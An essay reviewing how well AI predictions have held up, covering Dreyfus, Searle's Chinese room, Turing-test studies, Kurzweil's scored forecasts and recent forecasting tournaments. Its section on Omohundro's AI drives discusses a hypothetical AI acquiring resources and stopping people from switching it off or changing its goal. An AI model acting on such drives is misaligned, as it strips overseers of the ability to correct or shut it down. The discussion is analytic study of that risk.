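Dreyfus's classification of intelligent activities makes his overreach easy to check. One category covers riddles, translation that depends on context, and the recognition of distorted patterns, and he put "None" in the row for the kind of program that could handle them. Digital computers now do all three with neural networks, which are neither GOFAI nor a simulation of the brain's physics. Dreyfus was right that the methods had to change, but his argument left out the approach that worked, and he was wrong to think it would take different hardware. Shannon had come closer when he imagined a computer in which no single component has an easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network, except that the network runs as software on an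 ordinary digital machine.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, going only by their shapes. To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he still understands no Chinese. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

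A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. McCarthy defended the reply in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He argued that a man who had memorised the rules would be like a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. On this view, the program the man is running could understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

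Armstrong and his co-authors don't try to settle this. They point out that the argument depends on intuitions that other philosophers reject, and that it puts no limit on how well a machine can perform. So they look instead for predictions in the ideas around it, and find three:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AIs.
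- GOFAI will fail, because its supporters mistake labels for understanding. A program with a symbol called "block" doesn't thereby know what a block is.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does, other things being equal.

They count the predictions about philosophy and GOFAI as correct, citing the move away from GOFAI as proof. That seems too generous. Engineers replaced GOFAI with systems that learn from data, which doesn't show that philosophical progress on understanding helped them. GOFAI did fail, but that doesn't follow from Searle's argument, which allows a program of any kind to give perfect answers. He also said his conclusion applied to any program, so it counts against the neural networks that succeeded as much as against GOFAI. Dreyfus has a better claim to the GOFAI prediction because he gave reasons why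 the programs would perform badly.

The authors left the prediction about brain-like components open. They pictured two teams racing to pass the Turing test, one using standard programming and the other using brain-like parts. There is now evidence that an AI system has passed. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat with a human and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes and then say which was the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56 per cent with the same prompt. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38 per cent. The researchers also ran a version with 15-minute conversations, and they reported in the published paper, *Large language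 models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), that three systems had reached at least 50 per cent.

The time limit and the prompt are both reasons for doubt. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. A more recent experiment without a time limit had the opposite result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Judges identified the human correctly in 17 games and wrongly in 16, and were undecided in 3.

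Thirty-six games are too few to show that the judges had no ability. On Segersven and Henttonen's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. Many wrongly took slang as a sign of a human. Those who used what they knew about the weaknesses of language models did better, so practised judges might have caught the model more often. Still, the model passed in long conversations with a prompt it wrote itself, which resolves much of the earlier doubt.

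Which of the two imagined teams won depends on what counts as brain-like. Neural networks borrow their general design from the brain, so by a loose standard the brain-like team won. Searle's standard is stricter. He considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and compared it to a man opening and closing valves in water pipes laid out like those neurons. The pipes copy the pattern of firing but, he argued, lack the brain's physical power to produce understanding. By the same argument, a neural network run as software lacks that power too, so by Searle's standard the team using ordinary computers won. That would be only weak evidence against the prediction, because nobody put comparable effort into building an AI from physical brain-like parts.

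### Omohundro's AI drives

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AIs of almost any design would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed into them. One of his examples was a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess. Even without malice, it would have reason to improve itself, gain more computing resources and stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because these would help it play better.

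Armstrong and his co-authors separate a weak claim, that an AI could develop such drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They regard the weak claim as nearly certain, because each step in the example makes the computer better at what it was built to do. The strong claim needs further assumptions, which they identify by considering humans. If an AI could have any motivation that a human has, then what is true of AIs in general should also be true of people. Yet many people don't try to become more rational, and many turn down powerful careers. Anyone who accepts the strong claim must therefore believe either that superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from these people, or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

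The comparison is a good objection to calling the drives universal, but a weaker one to calling them likely. Many people want money and influence as a means to other things. Those who don't may have little to gain from them, since people can't copy themselves or run a thousand times faster, and have to keep the goodwill of others. An AI without these limits might get far more out of the same resources.

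Another assumption concerns utility functions, which assign each possible outcome a number for how much an agent values it. An expected utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Omohundro expected AIs to turn themselves into maximisers because other agents could otherwise exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, losing three dollars.

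The authors attribute this result to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Strictly, the theorem says that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and the losses come from separate arguments like the one above. In any case, the authors give several reasons why an AI might not bother to change:

- Nobody can calculate the expected utility of every action, so the AI would get only part of the benefit.
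- A maximiser sacrifices everything that its utility function leaves out. An AI that doesn't fully understand its own values might lose some of them for good.
- Humans aren't maximisers either, but they rarely fall for the same trick over and over. An AI that loses only small amounts has little reason to change.
- A group of agents might agree not to become maximisers in order to keep working together.

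Even if an AI becomes a maximiser, we can't predict its behaviour from that alone, because any sequence of actions fits some utility function. To predict dangerous behaviour, we must also assume that realistic AIs have fairly simple goals and pursue them at the expense of everything else. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh find this assumption plausible but unproven.

This last assumption seems less secure now than it did in 2014. Omohundro's chess computer has a single explicit goal, whereas developers train language models on human text and then on feedback, and nobody writes down a utility function for them. But the basic reasoning doesn't depend on where a goal comes from, because an AI agent trying to finish a long task will fail if someone switches it off.

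A single real case of an AI resisting shutdown to finish its task would confirm the weak claim. The strong claim is about how often this happens across many designs, so isolated incidents can't establish it. The cause also matters, because a model might resist shutdown after taking an instruction too literally or while imitating a character from its training text, and either could look like a drive to an observer.

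Critics kept proposing easy solutions to the danger, and defenders found a flaw every time, which the authors also count as evidence. This is a reason to distrust the next easy solution, but it is much weaker support for the strong claim, partly because the authors' own account says that the people who judged those exchanges were defending the thesis. The authors' more useful suggestion is to treat Omohundro's AI as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. Designers can then explain how their own system differs from the model and whether the difference makes it safer.

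### What five famous cases can show

The authors chose their cases for fame, which is a poor way to sample predictions. People remember Dreyfus partly because he was right about so much. Fewer remember Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI in 1961, four years before Dreyfus. Muehlhauser stopped reading the book after four chapters because its arguments were so weak. Including Taube in the study would make outsiders look worse.

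Fame also distorts the record of what people predicted. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The quotation is still famous, but Minsky denied saying it. Most early AI publications gave no indication of how fast their authors expected progress to be.

Dartmouth and Dreyfus show that a well-qualified group can be too optimistic while an outsider sees the problems. This is a difficulty for the authors' own tools because, as they concede, Dartmouth should have been the more reliable of the two by any reasonable measure. Five cases can't establish how often this happens, or the authors' conclusion that experts in general are overconfident. That would take many predictions with clear outcomes, and of the five predictors only Ray Kurzweil made enough of them to tally.

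## Scoring forecasts whose dates have passed: Kurzweil and later forecasters

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their second paper after 2009, so they could check his predictions for that year against events.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Armstrong and colleagues broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. The volunteers worked through the statements in random order so they couldn't choose the ones they found easiest. Kurzweil had obviously picked 2009 because it was ten years away, so a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The instructions stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning their future in 1999, not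 just impressive in hindsight.

The volunteers made 531 assessments, about three per statement, and 42 per cent of these rated the statement true or weakly true. One person judged all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the percentages by only about one point.

Other readers of the same predictions reached different scores. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, his account of the results, Armstrong reported that a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia had rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. That group's assessment was neither blinded nor randomised, so the 2014 paper gives it less weight. Armstrong had also assessed ten statements himself and found five at least partly true. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent) in another,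 and added that even the wrong predictions "were not all wrong".

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. This time there were 105 statements, and 34 people made 3,078 assessments. Kurzweil did considerably worse:

| Rating | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
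| False | 32% | 50% |

The second test was slightly stricter, because it allowed no extra years. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 and arguably true in 2020. The pandemic caused that change, so allowing a few extra months would have given him credit for an accident. Armstrong told the assessors to ignore the change.

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is basically right but about ten years early. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. Armstrong doubted that the errors would be so regular. He also pointed out that many of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so the score should rise over time anyway, provided technology keeps advancing. A better score in 2029 would therefore be only weak evidence that Kurzweil predicted the right sequence too early.

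### What a hit rate leaves out

Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but commenters pointed out that nobody knows what chance would be for statements like these. Almost any randomly generated claim about the future would be false, and anyone with a basic knowledge of the world could do better than random guessing. Kurzweil's score is also hard to compare with another forecaster's. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 (48 per cent) as hits. That is close to Kurzweil's 42 per cent for 2009, but the report's predictions cover only the year ahead, while Kurzweil was predicting ten years ahead.

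A fairer baseline would be what other people expected in 1999. One commenter, who read the book in high school when it came out, remembered noting in the margins which predictions they agreed with. Even notes from many such readers would give an incomplete comparison, because agreeing with a prediction is much easier than thinking of it.

Trivial statements raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the only interesting part of the prediction had failed. The 2019 prediction that the assessors found most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended this prediction because many people in 1999 were forecasting utopia.

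The statements also depend on each other. All 34 assessors agreed on only five of the predictions for 2019, all of which they rated false. All five assume that convincing virtual reality would be in common use, so one mistaken assumption made five predictions false. Likewise, a single correct guess about the falling cost of computing can make a dozen statements true.

Vague wording is harder to correct for. On the five-point scale, the assessors' ratings of a statement had an average standard deviation of 0.97, where 0 would mean perfect agreement and 1.4 an even spread over all five ratings. They disagreed most about whether computers were so common that a student not having one was "rarely an issue", which depends on what counts as rarely. Kurzweil presumably reads his own sentences more generously than strangers do, and he may know of products that the assessors had never heard of, which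 could explain some of the gap between his score and theirs.

### Kurzweil's model and his judgement

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that readers should pay more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgement. They took his score as a sign that extending exponential trends in computing works well, and his self-assessment as a sign that he doesn't make good use of feedback. They added that experts are often better at building a predictive model than at making predictions.

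This is plausible, but the scores don't separate the two. To predict how people would use cheap computers, Kurzweil needed both a trend in prices and a guess about what people would want. A proper test would score predictions that follow from the trend separately from those that need the guess. The failed predictions about virtual reality hint that the guesses were the weaker part. But some of his hardware predictions failed too, including one that carbon nanotube chips would be common by 2019.

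Armstrong and his co-authors were also selective about which model they recommended. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns is meant to explain the pace of biological evolution, technology and computing, and his Law of Time and Chaos extends the idea to the history of the universe. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed either law.

They then applied their counterfactual resiliency check. Meteor impacts or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can even lose technology, as happened in Tasmania. Anyone who accepts the law must deny that such events could have changed the timetable.

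Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns "almost certainly in error" and treat it as a literary device. As with Hanson's model, the check alone can't show that the law is wrong. They side with the usual view because Kurzweil has no expertise in evolution or cosmology. When they restrict the law to computing since about the mid-twentieth century, it passes the check for the same reasons as Moore's law. So they trust a modest model, in which computing keeps improving at a roughly exponential rate.

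### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

Later forecasting contests avoid several of the problems with scoring Kurzweil. The organisers fix the wording in advance and ask everyone the same questions, and the forecasters give probabilities. Even if nobody knows how hard a question was, the organisers can see who did better on it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran an early contest of this kind on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023 on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted events happened, while the superforecasters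 still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. But it quotes Steinhardt as saying only that progress was faster than forecasters expected, which doesn't support the comparison.

A larger test points the same way as the first account. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

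| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so the errors, like Kurzweil's about virtual reality, were not independent and count as fewer than four mistakes.

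It is also unclear how much of the experts' advantage on AI was skill. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their AI forecasts may have been more accurate simply because they were optimistic about their own field.

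Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The 95 predictions could not provide such a comparison. The result suggests that experts beat ordinary people at short-range forecasting in general, although the 1.82 figure covers all the subjects together, not AI alone.

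The tournament is also better evidence that models beat judgement than Kurzweil's record is. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favoured these rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

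### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

For a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most came through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and 73 per cent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

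| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
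| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because two errors cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low before the announcement and about 10 per cent too high after it.

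Revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 per cent of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58 per cent did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

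Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She made new forecasts on 14 January 2026, and a month later Planned Obsolescence (2026) described those on software engineering as "much too conservative".

The AI Futures Project made more detailed predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

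These authors also graded themselves, but unlike Kurzweil they reported that they had been substantially wrong. Their figure still depends on how they count. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally would have given a median pace of 84 per cent. They later estimated a pace of 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then they had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise may not mean that AI had sped up relative to the scenario.

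The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide the most systematic record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Some of its questions resolve according to what the panel itself says later, which is one way to handle a term as vague as AGI. But such questions are easy to misread, and the institute had to revise its report after readers found an error in how it had framed one.

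Few LEAP forecasts have come due, but early signs suggest that panellists underestimated AI progress. In the spring 2026 survey, they predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two.

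The other sign is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a survey of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The proof came about 14 months after the survey closed. If the chance were the same every year, 60 per cent by the end of 2040 would imply about 7 per cent for those 14 months. One such event doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but the error is in the same direction as most of the others.

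### From next year's benchmarks to human-level AI

Experts could now learn to forecast AI benchmarks better, because the questions are precise, similar ones come up every year, and the answers arrive within months. The improvement in Steinhardt's contest and the good benchmark forecasts for 2025 suggest that forecasters have learned something. The evidence is thin, though, because the contests differ in their questions and participants, and progress keeps changing speed. Someone who corrects for last year's error can easily miss in the other direction, as Cotra did.

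Accuracy on these questions has so far been little help in judging who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The 2025 survey allows a more direct test, because respondents also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

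One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. Erdil can expect benchmark progress as fast as Lifland does, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close such AI is, so better benchmark forecasts can't settle their dispute.

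The AI Futures Project rescales its scenario to try to derive long-range dates from short-range results. It calculates that if events continue at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, the date would be early 2028. This is a sensible way to use feedback, but it assumes that the scenario has the right steps in the right order and that only the speed is wrong. The idea that Kurzweil is right but ten years early rests on the same assumption.

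Kurzweil's own date for human-level AI is 2029, so that forecast can soon be scored too. Most forecasters expect it later, but his date is no longer eccentric. In February 2026 the Metaculus community, a large group of online forecasters, gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the future of AI, *Situational Awareness*. The LEAP experts, using a demanding definition, gave it a 25 per cent chance only by 2039. Kurzweil's record doesn't help much in choosing between these dates, because most of the statements the volunteers judged were about products and habits, and his forecasts were already much less accurate at twenty years than at ten.
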